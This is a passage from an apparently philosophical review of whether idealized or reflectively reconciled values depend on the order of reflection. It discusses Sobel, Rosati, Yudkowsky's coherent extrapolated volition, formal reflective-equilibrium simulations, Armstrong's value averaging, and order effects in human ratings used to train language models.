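Sobel himself raised the most direct difficulty about order, in a 1994 paper, *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*. It concerns people who must choose between whole ways of life. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What is good for a person depends on which of the lives open to her she would prefer if she were fully informed about all of them.
2. Being fully informed about a life includes knowing what it is like to live it, and descriptions can't convey all of this.
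3. She must therefore experience the lives herself and then compare them from a single point of view.
4. If she lives them one after another and remembers them, the earlier lives will colour her experience of the later ones.
5. Some lives are the way they are partly because the people living them don't know the alternatives.
6. So no sequence of remembered lives can give her accurate experience of them all, and what she misses depends on the sequence.

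The fourth step is a psychological claim that someone could dispute by imagining a person with unusual powers of concentration, but the fifth is harder to dispute. Sobel's example is an Amish woman who doesn't know what other lives the surrounding society offers. Someone who has already spent forty years as a lawyer in Chicago can join the community and come to love its customs, but she can't find out what it is like never to have known anything else. If she lives the Amish life first, she can have that experience, but she loses others, such as growing up without religion in a city.

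A defender of full information can reply that the person should forget each life before living the next, then recover all her memories at the end. This answers the fourth and fifth steps, because she would experience each life as if she had lived no other.

Sobel worried that when the memories return, recovering so many lives at once might drive the person mad, and saw no reason to assume that she would then have a single, reliable point of view from which to compare them. She would remember loving the Amish life as someone devoted to God, and loving the lawyer's life as someone who thought religion was a waste of time. A memory of devotion can seem embarrassing to a person who has lost her faith, and she may no longer be able to recall what was good about it. If the memories return one by one, the theory again has to specify an order, and if they all return together, it has to specify what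 sort of person is remembering them.

If the woman compares the lives as she was before living any of them, the comparison has a fixed starting point. But she then judges the lives by her old values, although living them might have given her good reasons to change those values. If the lives do change her, she has to combine conflicting changes, and amnesia has only postponed the problem. Sending a separate copy of her into each life leads to the same difficulty. Each copy's experience is unaffected by the other lives, but the copies must then either describe their lives to one another, which isn't enough according to the second step, or somehow merge into one person.

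This is a strong argument against a perfect comparison of all possible lives, but it applies to fewer choices than it may seem. Lonnie, for example, can find out what to drink without living a second life. The argument also doesn't show that different sequences would lead to different preferences. The woman might get a slightly distorted impression of every life and still rank forty years in prison last, whatever order she experienced the lives in. Order is most likely to matter when two lives are both attractive and enjoying either depends on attitudes that the other would destroy.

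### Information that changes the person

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that becoming fully informed raises a more basic problem than memory. To appreciate a life, a person needs the right temperament and sensibilities as well as facts about it, and different lives call for different temperaments and sensibilities. Someone who needs constant excitement may be unable to see what a monk finds in his routine, however long she follows it. To become fully informed, she would have to acquire the traits needed to appreciate every life, including traits that conflict. Rosati asks why the preferences of such a person, if she is even possible, should have any authority over the woman who began the process.

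Rosati's objection isn't mainly about order, but it suggests another way order can matter. The traits a person acquires from one life affect what she can appreciate in the next. If she begins with the monk's life and learns patience, she may come to see the racing driver's life as childish. If she begins with the driver's life, she may find the monastery unbearable and learn nothing from it. An idealization that changes only her beliefs avoids this problem, but by Rosati's argument it would leave her poorly informed about most lives.

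A defender of the full-information ideal can retreat to a more modest one, in which a person knows much more than she does now and remains recognizably herself. This protects the authority of her preferences, but the theorist then has to decide what to leave out. Including a year in the monastery could produce a different adviser than including a year at the racetrack, though both advisers would know much more than she does.

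### Conflicts that facts don't settle

Even without these problems about learning, the man with the suit could have all the facts and still have to give up one of his claims. Philosophers who follow David Hume, including many subjectivists, have particular reason to expect this, because Hume thought that facts alone never imply what anyone ought to do.

So the man also needs a way to balance his convictions against one another. A theorist could supply one, such as a rule that favours simple principles over strong intuitions about cases. A physicist can defend simplicity by pointing out that simple theories have often made correct predictions, but a subjectivist can't use that defence, because he thinks there is no correct answer about values until the procedure has produced one.

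The theorist could instead use whatever rule the man endorses. But the man may be as undecided about rules as he is about suits, and which rule he endorses may depend on whether he has just read Peter Singer or a book on tailoring. Asking which rule he would endorse once idealized is circular, since the theorist needs the rule to idealize him. That test is also too easy to pass, because a process that turned the man into a miser would also give him a miser's reasons for approving of it.

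This argument supports the existence of several possible endpoints better than it supports path dependence in the strict sense. If the man has no settled way of balancing his convictions, his endpoint is open even before we consider order. Order could settle it, but so could unrelated factors such as the weather.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's proposal faces these problems for everyone alive at once. In his 2004 text, Yudkowsky calls the process that works out what someone would want on reflection the *dynamic*. He uses *spread* for unpredictability in the result, *muddle* for self-contradiction in it, and *distance* for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The person would readily agree with a result at a short distance but would find one at a long distance incomprehensible.

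Spread can be large when the question is hard. Yudkowsky imagines Fred, the man with the two boxes, as a hunter-gatherer who must decide how to program an AI but has never heard of artificial intelligence. Fred would need years of education, and Yudkowsky thinks that different possible future Freds would probably write different AIs. Either chance or order could explain those differences. But Yudkowsky also describes how, when someone is unsure what kind of person he wants to become, hundreds or millions of later decisions may depend on that early choice. Growth can also reduce spread. For example, a man who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were nicer.

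By design, the dynamic must settle which desires a person wants it to count before it works out what that person wants overall. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve. He says he is protecting other people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. Yudkowsky would work out what Fred would think if he hated less, find that he would be horrified by the plan, and conclude that Fred's volition doesn't include killing Steve.

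This is convincing because Fred's wishes about his own character agree. Suppose Steve once hurt Fred's brother, and Fred also wishes he were more loyal. If the process first makes him more forgiving, he may come to see fierce loyalty as a fault and stop wishing for it. If it first makes him more loyal, he may come to see forgiving Steve as a betrayal. Either first step grants one of his original wishes but also changes how much he cares about the other, so an early step could settle the conflict before Fred has thought about it. Alternating small changes toward each wish, instead of granting one completely first, might reduce this effect, but would not remove it if a slight initial advantage tended to grow.

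Yudkowsky saw a related risk in the choice of the dynamic. He meant CEV only as a starting point, which could rewrite or replace itself if people would want that on reflection. But different starting definitions might still settle into different "self-consistent attractors", or stable final definitions, so he suggested surveying the possibilities to see whether one stands out as best. He also accepted that the programmers' choices could shape humanity's future, as could something as trivial as a bird chirping outside their window.

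He did want to avoid irreversible first steps, which was one of his reasons for starting with humanity's combined wishes. A process that starts there could later decide to follow each person's wishes separately. But if it starts with separate individuals, they have no way to redesign the rules by which their wishes interact, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent.

### Which orders of argument are acceptable?

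Four years later, Yudkowsky's *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008) responded to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had summarized Yudkowsky's view as "I should do X" meaning "I would attempt X if I were fully informed". Yudkowsky rejected the summary by comparing two calculators. When someone presses 2 + 3, one calculates the sum of two and three. The other calculates what it is about to display, so whatever it displays is correct. He thinks moral reasoning is like the first calculator. People ask a fixed question, such as how to save their friends from harm and how everyone can have more fun, even if they can't state it in full.

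This would stop a person's values from being right merely because some process produced them. But Yudkowsky counts how someone responds to moral arguments as part of her fixed question, so her answer might still depend on the order in which she hears them. In the discussion below the essay, he granted that different orders might "send us into distinct attractors", since people aren't very coherent to begin with. Another participant pointed out that he would then need a way to tell approved orders from unapproved ones. Yudkowsky's main idea was for an AI to search all the orders and consider how far the results cohere, instead of looking for one best path. Someone else asked whether hitting a person with an iron rod would count as an argument, which was a reasonable question because an AI searching every order would still need a rule for what to include.

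Ord raised a different problem. Suppose a person approves of adopting a second set of values, and once she held those she would approve of adopting a third, but by her present values she doesn't approve of the third. Ord asked, "Did two good changes make a bad change?" Yudkowsky called this progress, and observed that the ancient Greeks might be horrified by parts of modern civilization.

He may be right about the Greeks, but approval at each step is weak evidence of progress. A person whose values change one approved step at a time could be led astray like Ann, Ben and Cara, who, by majority votes, chose a budget they all liked less. Being horrified by the endpoint doesn't prove that she has gone wrong, since people have been horrified by real improvements. But she needs a reason to trust the whole sequence other than that she would agree to each step when she came to it.

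Critics of CEV have added mood as another influence. The arguments someone comes to trust may depend on how she felt when she first heard them and on which others she already trusted. This seems likely over an afternoon, because the order of two trolley cases easily affects people's verdicts. Over a very long period of reflection, she would hear each argument again in other moods, so the effect should fade unless something preserves it, such as an early decision to stop reading a philosopher she thought foolish.

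### The case for a single endpoint

The philosopher Michael Smith gave the best-known argument that idealized values would converge in *The Moral Problem* (1994). In his view, a person has a reason to do something in certain circumstances if everyone, were they fully rational, would want it done in those circumstances. Fully rational people have all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and have made their desires as coherent and unified as possible, much as someone seeking reflective equilibrium does. If they still wanted different things, there would be no reasons of this kind, so Smith needs their desires to converge whatever desires they started with.

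Smith's claim that everyone would converge from every starting point is stronger than path independence. It implies that each person would reach the same endpoint by every route, so a single fully rational person with two possible endpoints would refute it. Smith could reply that anyone who ended up somewhere else can't have been fully rational, but he would then need a way to find the fault in that person's reasoning without looking at where it led. Otherwise convergence is true by definition and doesn't help anyone choose a route.

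Smith's evidence for convergence comes from the history of moral argument. People have come to agree on questions that once divided them, such as slavery, and he thinks that many remaining disagreements persist because people defer to authority or haven't reflected properly. This is good evidence that argument can bring together people who start with different values, but weaker evidence that the order of the arguments doesn't matter, because humanity has gone through its arguments only once. Many of the people who now agree have inherited much the same arguments in much the same order, and might have agreed on something else after a different history. The evidence would be stronger if societies with little contact had reached the same conclusions by different routes.

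Some researchers who work on getting AI to act on human values also expect humanity to reach the same endpoint no matter who starts the process. They point out that human brains are very similar, and that people have converged on many moral questions even though their circumstances have changed enormously. Some disagreements, such as those between religions, depend on factual beliefs that people might give up if they were better informed. Others don't need a common answer, just as people who prefer chocolate ice cream can live happily alongside people who prefer vanilla.

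These are reasons to expect more agreement than there is now, but they rely on cases in which different values lead to similar choices. In ordinary life, someone who values both pleasure and achievement can usually pursue them together, since most people enjoy doing something well. If a machine could give her more pleasure than any achievement ever had, she would have to decide which she cared about more. Two people who had agreed all their lives might decide differently, and the same person might decide differently depending on her earlier experiences. The more knowledge and power an idealized person has, the more of these choices she will face, so past agreement may be a poor guide to what she would choose.

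Values might also converge for a while and then stop. People walking down into a wide valley from different hillsides get closer to one another, but they may come to rest in different hollows in its floor. If reflection works this way, more of it would bring people's values closer together, but even unlimited reflection might not make them identical. The man with the suit might stop being indifferent to distant children whichever route he took, but how much he gave to save them could still depend on the route.

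Full information may offer some protection against path dependence. A fully informed person would know what values she would have reached by every other route, and why. The woman who read the novel first gives strangers a weight of 30%. On learning that she would have ended at 40% had she started with the essay, she might decide that neither figure deserves special trust and settle on 35%. If she would also have settled on 35% after starting with the essay, the reading order no longer matters. But she might instead conclude that 40% gives strangers too much weight, while the version of her who started with the essay concludes that 30% gives them too little. Each would then keep her own figure despite knowing everything about the other's route.

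## What happens when a reconciliation procedure is written down and run?

Philosophers recommended reflective equilibrium for decades without saying exactly which belief a person should revise, or when. If two people use such a method and reach different conclusions, it is hard to tell whether the order of revision made the difference or whether they applied the method differently. A few researchers have since written procedures precise enough for a computer to follow, so they can run a procedure repeatedly from the same starting values and list every outcome it reaches.

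### A formal model of reflective equilibrium

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun 2021) represents a topic as a fixed list of sentences and their negations, together with arguments that show which sentences imply which. A person's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts. They may conflict, as long as she never accepts both a sentence and its negation. Her *theory* is a consistent set of principles from the same list.

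Three scores, each at most 1, measure how well she is doing:

- *Account* is high when her theory implies her commitments and little else.
- *Systematicity* is high when a few principles imply a lot.
- *Faithfulness* is high when she keeps the commitments she started with. Adding new ones costs nothing.

Suppose the list has N sentences, not counting negations. Account is 1 − (D/N)², where D adds 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each implication of the theory that she hasn't accepted. A theory with *p* principles that imply *m* sentences, counting the principles themselves, has a systematicity of 1 − ((*p* − 1)/*m*)². Faithfulness is 1 − (L/N)², where L is the number of initial commitments she no longer holds. Her overall score is a weighted average of the three, and in the main examples the weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity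 and 0.10 for faithfulness.

The person alternates between two steps. She keeps her commitments fixed and adopts whichever theory gives the highest overall score, then keeps that theory fixed and adopts the best commitments. She stops when neither step changes anything. If several options tie for best, she keeps her current one if it is among them, and otherwise picks at random.

Beisbart and colleagues prove that her score never falls and that she always reaches a stopping point. But she may not reach the best state overall, because each step changes only her theory or only her commitments. They call a best state a *full* equilibrium only if the theory implies all of her commitments and nothing else.

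### The suit again

The case of the man with the suit is small enough to work out by hand. His list has three sentences, (a), (b) and (c). He starts out committed to all of them, and any two imply that the third is false. In the first step, three theories tie for best: (a) with (b), (a) with (c), and (b) with (c). Suppose he picks (a) and (c). In the next step he gives up (b) and accepts that he may not buy the suit. He then stops.

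| His position | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles (a) and (c), still committed to all three claims | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Principles (a) and (c), having rejected (b) | 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Principle (a) only, with no view on (b) or (c) | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.96 |

He stops in the middle row, although the bottom row scores higher. To reach the bottom row, he would have to drop a principle and two commitments at the same time, because dropping either the principle or the commitments alone would lower his score.

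In the bottom row he avoids the conflict by having no opinion about suits, and most people would prefer the answer he actually reached. The scoring is at fault because it gives any theory with a single principle full marks for systematicity, however little the theory implies. Such trivial results are rare on longer lists, but they are a reason not to assume that the highest-scoring answer is the right one.

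The tie in the first step matters more here. It gives the man the same three endpoints as under priority to the past, but for a different reason. He compares every theory at once, so it makes no difference whether he thought about the pond or the tailor first. If he already holds one of the tied theories, he keeps it. Otherwise, he picks one at random. He won't buy the suit if he has just read Peter Singer and come away with (a) and (c), but he will if he has just come from an argument that distance matters and holds (a) and (b). So order can affect the result through the tie-breaking rule, even though the rest of the procedure ignores it.

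The model gives all of a person's commitments equal strength, which probably produces more ties than real people face. If the man were less sure of (c) than of the others, he would have a reason to give it up. Beisbart and colleagues left strengths out to keep the model simple, and say that adding them would be easy.

### How often do ties matter?

Beisbart and colleagues tried the process on a list of seven sentences with 500 random sets of initial commitments. It stopped at a best state 95% of the time, and 88% of the time when they instead varied the weights at random. These are good results, but a topic can have more than one best state. In one of their examples, two rival principles explain a person's commitments equally well, and a random choice in the first step decides which one she ends up with.

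Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, measured how often this happens. He generated 13,000 artificial topics of seven sentences each, with two random sets of initial commitments per topic, and followed every branch that a tie could produce. He points out that ties are the only source of path dependence in the model, because the model never revises sentences one after another.

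Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 could lead to a full equilibrium. From 10,440 of these (77%), only one full equilibrium was reachable. The other 23% had at least two, so a person could start with the same commitments, make no mistakes and still finish with different values. (Computer scientists would say that the procedure is not *confluent*, meaning that its branches need not rejoin.)

The 23% figure is not a reliable estimate for real people, because Freivogel set the weights at values that produced many full equilibria and ignored stopping points that fell short of one. His topics also had few elements. He mentions a realistic application, to the precautionary principle, with over a hundred, and expects longer lists to produce more ties. Strengths of commitment would reduce the number of ties.

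Different starting values had a much larger effect than ties. Freivogel found 2,444 topics in which each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, but the two equilibria were the same in only 648 of them (27%). The process did bring positions closer, however. Only 7% of the pairs of initial commitments were compatible, meaning that someone could hold both sets without contradiction, compared with 31% of the pairs of endpoints.

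He also tested the old objection that reflective equilibrium can justify anything. For each of 30 topics, he ran the model from all 2,186 possible sets of initial commitments. In the median topic, 870 of these sets led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only 22 different ones, so the process rules out a great deal. Still, in every topic, each sentence appeared in at least one full equilibrium, and so did its negation, so someone determined to defend a particular claim could always have found a starting point that led to it. Breaking ties differently from the same starting point gave far less freedom. Only eight of 30,879 individual runs had endpoints that between them included every sentence and every negation.

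Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium is best understood as allowing several justified views, but not all views. He adds that people who discover they have reached very different equilibria should treat this as a reason to keep revising. The simulated people could not do this because they never met.

### Revising one belief at a time

People can't compare every possible theory at once. One reconstruction of Judith Jarvis Thomson's article on the trolley problem uses 25 sentences, which allow about 850 billion sets of commitments. Someone who considered one set per second would need about 27,000 years to complete a single step of the procedure.

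Freivogel and Cacean's *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (2024) therefore tests a version in which each step can change the person's attitude to only one sentence. It also tests a simpler, linear scoring rule without the squares. In all, it covers 576,000 setups, with lists of six to nine sentences and 36 combinations of weights.

| Scoring | What each step can change | Stopping points that are best states | Approximate stopping points per setup |
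|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The whole theory or all commitments | 76% | 3.2 |
| Original | One sentence | 33% | 4.1 |
| Linear | The whole theory or all commitments | 73% | 2.2 |
| Linear | One sentence | 45% | 1.6 |

Revising one sentence at a time clearly leads to worse stopping points. The person gets stuck wherever improvement would require two changes at once, as the man with the suit did, and the problem got worse as the lists got longer. The effect on the number of stopping points is less clear, because the number rose under the original scoring and fell under the linear one. It also varied widely around these averages, from one in some setups to dozens in others.

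Even a person who always reached a best state might not have a single answer, because 62% of setups had more than one best state under the original scoring. This is much higher than Freivogel's 23%, partly because Freivogel and Cacean included many weight combinations that he avoided, and partly because they counted all best states, including those the process never reached.

The simulated person in these runs still always makes the most valuable single change available, while a real person is more likely to revise whichever belief came up in conversation. Revising that way would bring the simulated person closer to List's model, in which order matters whenever someone's initial dispositions conflict. The simulations don't measure how far it would move her endpoint.

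### Cases that arrive one by one

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, model a person who meets new cases over time, much as philosophers meet new thought experiments. Each case is a list of yes-or-no features. The person's rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is how far another case may differ from the central one and still be accepted. Some cases come with an intuition that she should accept or reject them. When an intuition conflicts with her rule, she can move the central case, change the tolerance, ignore the intuition or postpone the case. Once she accepts or rejects a case, that verdict stands.

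Suppose a woman is working out which lies are acceptable. Her central case is a small, kind lie, told to a stranger, that nobody ever discovers, and she tolerates a difference in one feature. She then considers two lies that both seem fine to her:

- She tells a murderer, who is a stranger, that his intended victim has left town. The lie is neither small nor kind to him, but he never finds out.
- She praises a friend's terrible cooking. The lie is small and kind, but she tells it to a friend, who finds out.

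Each lie differs from her central case in two features, so her rule forbids both. If she considers the murderer first, she can move her central case by one feature to allow that lie. But the two lies differ from each other in all four features, and no rule with a tolerance of one can cover both. She therefore has to ignore her intuition about the cooking and conclude that she should have told her friend the truth. If she considers the cooking first, she ends up having to be honest with the murderer. (Kant reached that conclusion too, by another route.)

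The order matters here only because she responds by moving her central case. If she raised her tolerance to two features instead, she would accept both lies in either order. In the simulations, too, agents who mostly adjusted their tolerance reached fewer different equilibria than those who mostly moved their central case.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated communities of ten agents that never communicated. When the agents had little in common, they reached close to ten different equilibria. They agreed much more when they shared a starting rule, a usual way of handling conflicts, a ranking of features by importance, the proportion of cases with intuitions, and the order in which they considered the cases. Even then they didn't always agree, because each agent occasionally departed from its usual way of handling conflicts, and a small difference early on could affect everything after it.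 More intuitions made agreement less likely, because each one gave agents another chance to change their rules in different ways.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter report that considering the cases in different orders increased the divergence, but they give no separate figure for the effect of order. Their results therefore don't show how much of the disagreement would remain if order were the only difference.

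They defend the rule that verdicts are final as a simplification that makes equilibrium easier to reach. The rule does guarantee that each agent reaches equilibrium, but it also gives early cases a power they lack in reflective equilibrium as Rawls described it, where the woman could reconsider the case of the murderer. The model is probably a better guide to institutions that are reluctant to reopen old decisions, such as courts that follow precedent, than to a person thinking alone.

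### Averaging over every order

Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, wanted a way for an AI to turn one person's contradictory values into a single consistent goal. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, he argues that earlier attempts aimed for too much elegance, and either threw away most of what people care about or analysed a tiny part of it very thoroughly. He aims only for an adequate result, which should not be disastrous by the person's current values and should give any strongly held value a strong influence unless the person's other values firmly oppose it.

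The AI first estimates a weight for each value. If someone likes bacon but wants to stay slim, the AI adds the two goals in proportion to their weights and looks for the best compromise. The order of addition doesn't change the total, so there is no path dependence yet.

The difficulty comes from *meta-values*, which are values about other values, such as the belief that short-term desires matter less. A meta-value can raise or lower the weight of another value, which may in turn affect the weight of a third, and the chain may lead back to where it started. Armstrong's solution is to put the values in some order and adjust each one using only those before it. Let *w*(*v*) be the original weight of value *v*, and *e*(*u*, *v*) the degree to which value *u* approves of *v*, which is negative if it disapproves. The adjusted weight of *v* is then

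*w*′(*v*) = max(0, *w*(*v*) + the sum of *w*′(*u*) × *e*(*u*, *v*) over every *u* that comes before *v*).

The result depends on the order, so he calculates it for every possible order and takes the average.

Suppose Fred's wish to be more forgiving has a weight of 0.8 and his wish to be more loyal has a weight of 0.6. He completely disapproves of each wish when he judges it by the other, so *e* is −1 in both directions.

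| Order | Forgiveness | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Forgiveness first | 0.8 | 0 |
| Loyalty first | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 |

If forgiveness comes first, it eliminates loyalty. If loyalty comes first, it becomes the stronger of the two. Averaging the two results keeps both values and leaves forgiveness ahead, which seems a fair reflection of Fred's starting values. This is a simple version of Yudkowsky's suggestion that an AI should search all the orders in which a person might hear moral arguments, applied to values instead of arguments.

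Averaging gives every order equal weight, however, and some orders are sometimes better than others. The belief that short-term desires matter less is about desires like the one for bacon, but the desire for bacon isn't about the belief, so it would be natural to settle the belief first, as a court settles validity before liability. Under Armstrong's rule, the belief comes first in only half of the orders, so it has only about half the effect it should. The number of orders also grows quickly. Ten values can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, although an AI could estimate the average from a sample.

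Armstrong also has to deal with values that a person hasn't formed yet. He gives the example of someone who has never thought about liposuction. She will oppose it if she first hears it described as a way for lazy people to cheat, but not if she first hears it described as a way for efficient people to optimise. He proposes that the AI average over the futures in which she thinks about the question without undue influence from the AI. The result depends heavily on which futures those are, and he says that defining them is vitally important and unfinished.

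A similar gap appears when he works through an example from population ethics. An imaginary person has a vague preference for the greatest total happiness, some egalitarian feelings, and a stock of examples from history and fiction. The AI predicts her responses to two well-known arguments. She would accept that adding extra people with worthwhile lives can't make the world worse, but recoil from the idea that maximizing total happiness could favour an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. The AI then combines these predicted reactions into a compromise.

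Armstrong acknowledges that the result depends on when the AI stops and treats the person's preferences as fixed, and on which arguments she has considered by then. People test principles against whatever examples come to mind, and he chose these two arguments because philosophers in the field already know them. Averaging over the possible orders of the values on a list does not correct for the order in which a person encountered the arguments that put those values on the list.

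Armstrong is fairly relaxed about such arbitrary choices because he would keep almost every value in at least a weakened form. A different order might then give equality somewhat more or less weight without removing it. This is reassuring as long as people's values can coexist, but less so for a yes-or-no decision, where a small change in weights could reverse the answer. His examples use invented people and hand-picked numbers, so they explain the scheme but provide no evidence about how often such reversals would happen.

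### Changing as little as possible

Another approach starts from a person's inconsistent preferences and looks for the closest consistent ones. niplav (2023), a pseudonymous blogger, compares two ways of doing this, and *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* explains them at greater length. (The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are the standard conditions for rational choice under risk.) Each option is a point, with an arrow to every option the person likes less. If the arrows form a loop, the person's preferences are cyclic.

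One method reverses as few preferences as possible to get a consistent ranking. The other, *Hodge decomposition*, uses the strength of each preference. It splits these strengths into a part that fits a single score for each option and a cyclic part, which it discards.

Take the woman choosing among three jobs, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Reversing any one of the arrows breaks the loop, so the first method gives three rankings and no way to choose among them:

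- A, B, C
- B, C, A
- C, A, B

Now suppose she prefers A to B by 3 points, B to C by 3, and C to A by only 1. When someone has compared every pair, Hodge decomposition ranks the options by their total margins. A's total is 2 (it wins by 3 and loses by 1), B's is 0, and C's is −2. The ranking is therefore A, B, C, which contradicts only her weakest preference, C over A. If all three preferences were equally strong, every option would total zero and they would tie.

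Neither method depends on the order in which the woman received the offers, because both use all the arrows at once. When the arrows form a perfectly balanced loop, reversing arrows produces several answers, so she needs a tie-breaking rule, which could make the result depend on order again. Hodge decomposition instead ranks the jobs as tied, which arguably represents her preferences more accurately, but she still has to choose one. Hodge decomposition also requires a measure of how strong her preferences are, and the experiments on arbitrary prices suggest that an irrelevant number can influence how people express that strength.

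niplav tests the methods against seven criteria and finds that two of the criteria are incompatible, so no method can satisfy them all. Gambles cause further trouble. There niplav tries two ways of representing inconsistent preferences and finds neither satisfactory. That is a serious limitation for anyone hoping to use these methods on real decisions, few of which come with certain outcomes.

### Asking people which values are wiser

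The procedures described so far used artificial sentences or invented people. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried a procedure on a representative sample of 500 Americans. They wanted to combine people's values into a target for training language models, and chose three deliberately divisive questions that someone might ask a chatbot, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion.

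A language model interviewed each participant about what the chatbot should pay attention to when answering, then summarized the result on a *values card*. Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as something a person uses to make choices and cares about for its own sake, which excludes slogans such as "pro-choice". The value on a card might instead be helping the girl make her own decision without imposing an agenda, or helping her find people with more experience of life.

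Participants then judged which of two values was wiser in a given context. Each judgment becomes an arrow in a *moral graph* that points from the less wise value to the wiser one, and the values that people most often consider wiser rank highest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, although nobody had designated these women experts. Of the participants, 89% felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't judged wisest.

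The graph does not record the order in which people gave their answers. But majority judgments about which value is wiser can still form cycles, and anyone who wanted a single value from a cyclic graph would face the same choice as niplav. If an AI used the amendment procedure instead, the order of comparisons would decide the winner, as it did in the three-voter committee.

Order could also affect the answers before they reach the graph. Participants reported leaving the interview with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. They may have discovered values they already had or formed new ones while talking to the chatbot. If they formed new ones, a chatbot that asked about family before freedom might have produced different cards. Approval ratings can't show which happened, since people could be equally happy with either set of cards.

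Klingefjord and colleagues leave training a model on the graph for later work. They also say their approach is not well suited to situations that are fundamentally about power, where one side can gain only if the other loses. Two people who want different things for the girl may well agree that it is wise to help her think, but they are less likely to agree on which of them should write the abortion law.

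## Does the order of human feedback and training change what an AI model learns?

Chatbot developers train their models on human judgments, and the order of both the judging and the training can affect the result. Raters judge one item after another, so each judgment may depend on the one before. Developers also train the model in stages, and each stage starts from the model the previous one produced.

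### How ratings become a model

Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), they train it to imitate good answers to sample prompts. Raters then compare pairs of answers, and their choices become *preference data*. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers use these data to train a *reward model* to score answers. If two answers score *r*₁ and *r*₂, the reward model predicts that raters will prefer the first with probability σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so equal scores mean an even chance. Developers then train the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version. A popular shortcut, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference data. It raises the ratio of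 a preferred answer's probability to a rejected answer's, compared with the same ratio in a fixed copy of the model called the *reference*.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that this approach commonly assumes a stable preference behind the ratings. Individual choices vary, but the variation is assumed to be noise that averages out. If raters are as sensitive to order as people answering polls and moral dilemmas, some of the variation may not average out.

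### What the rater saw just before

Much of the research on order among raters concerns older tasks, such as judging translations or spotting hate speech. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested whether online workers' scores depended on the previous item. They used the equation

*Y*ₜ = β₀ + β₁*Y*ₜ₋₁ + β₂*G*ₜ + noise,

where *Y*ₜ is a worker's score for item *t*, *Y*ₜ₋₁ is the same worker's score for the item before, and *G*ₜ is a benchmark score for item *t*, taken from experts or from the average of many workers. If workers judge each item on its merits, β₁ is zero.

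For machine translations, β₁ was positive, meaning that a good translation slightly raised the score of the next one. It was 0.03 for the most reliable workers and 0.19 for those who failed quality checks. In two tasks with only two possible answers, β₁ was negative. When workers judged which of two events happened first, their odds of giving an answer were roughly 40% lower if they had just given the same one. They may have expected the answers to alternate, like gamblers who think red is due after a run of black.

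The effect on translations faded with practice. Among the most reliable workers, β₁ fell from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-item batch to 0.015 in the last third. Averaging over workers reduced the effect but did not remove it, because they had all seen the items in the same order and so shared the same bias. Translations that followed a bad one scored 0.18 standard deviations lower than those that followed a good one in a single worker's ratings, and 0.12 lower in the average of 15 workers' ratings. Mathur and colleagues expect rankings of whole translation systems to be safe, since each system's output follows good and bad items about equally often. But the scores of individual translations remain biased, and someone training a model would use those scores.

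### Hate speech first or second

The previous item can also push judgments the other way. *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022) reports preliminary results from about a thousand people who labelled tweets. They labelled the same middling tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after seeing less hateful ones, but 33% after seeing more hateful ones. This is a *contrast effect*, in which an item seems milder next to something worse.

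The order of questions about a single tweet may matter too. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*, varied whether annotators judged hate speech or offensive language first. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, give the results:

| Questions | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen | 41.3% | 40.0% |
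| Hate speech first | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Offensive language first | 39.3% | 33.8% |

Asking about hate speech first raised the share of tweets labeled as hate speech by about seven percentage points, but skipped questions may explain part of this increase. In Eckman and colleagues' design, annotators who found a tweet inoffensive were not asked whether it was hate speech.

Kern and colleagues avoided this problem by having annotators answer both questions about every tweet. They randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of the task that all used the same 3,000 tweets.

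| Version of the task | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Tweet by tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Tweet by tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

In three of the four comparisons, annotators used a label less often when its question came second. The largest gap was 4.6 points, for offensive language in the last two rows. Putting the questions on separate screens made at least as much difference as changing their order.

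Kern and colleagues then trained BERT, an older language model, separately on each version's labels. They tested the resulting models on labels pooled from all five versions, using balanced accuracy, which gives hateful and harmless tweets equal weight. For hate speech, the models averaged 70.4% after training on the tweet-by-tweet labels with hate speech first, and 68.1% with offensive language first. When annotators had instead finished one question for all the tweets before starting the other, the averages were 70.1% and 69.6%. Predictions also differed between models trained on the two tweet-by-tweet versions, with agreement of 0.78 for hate speech and 0.87 for offensive language, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

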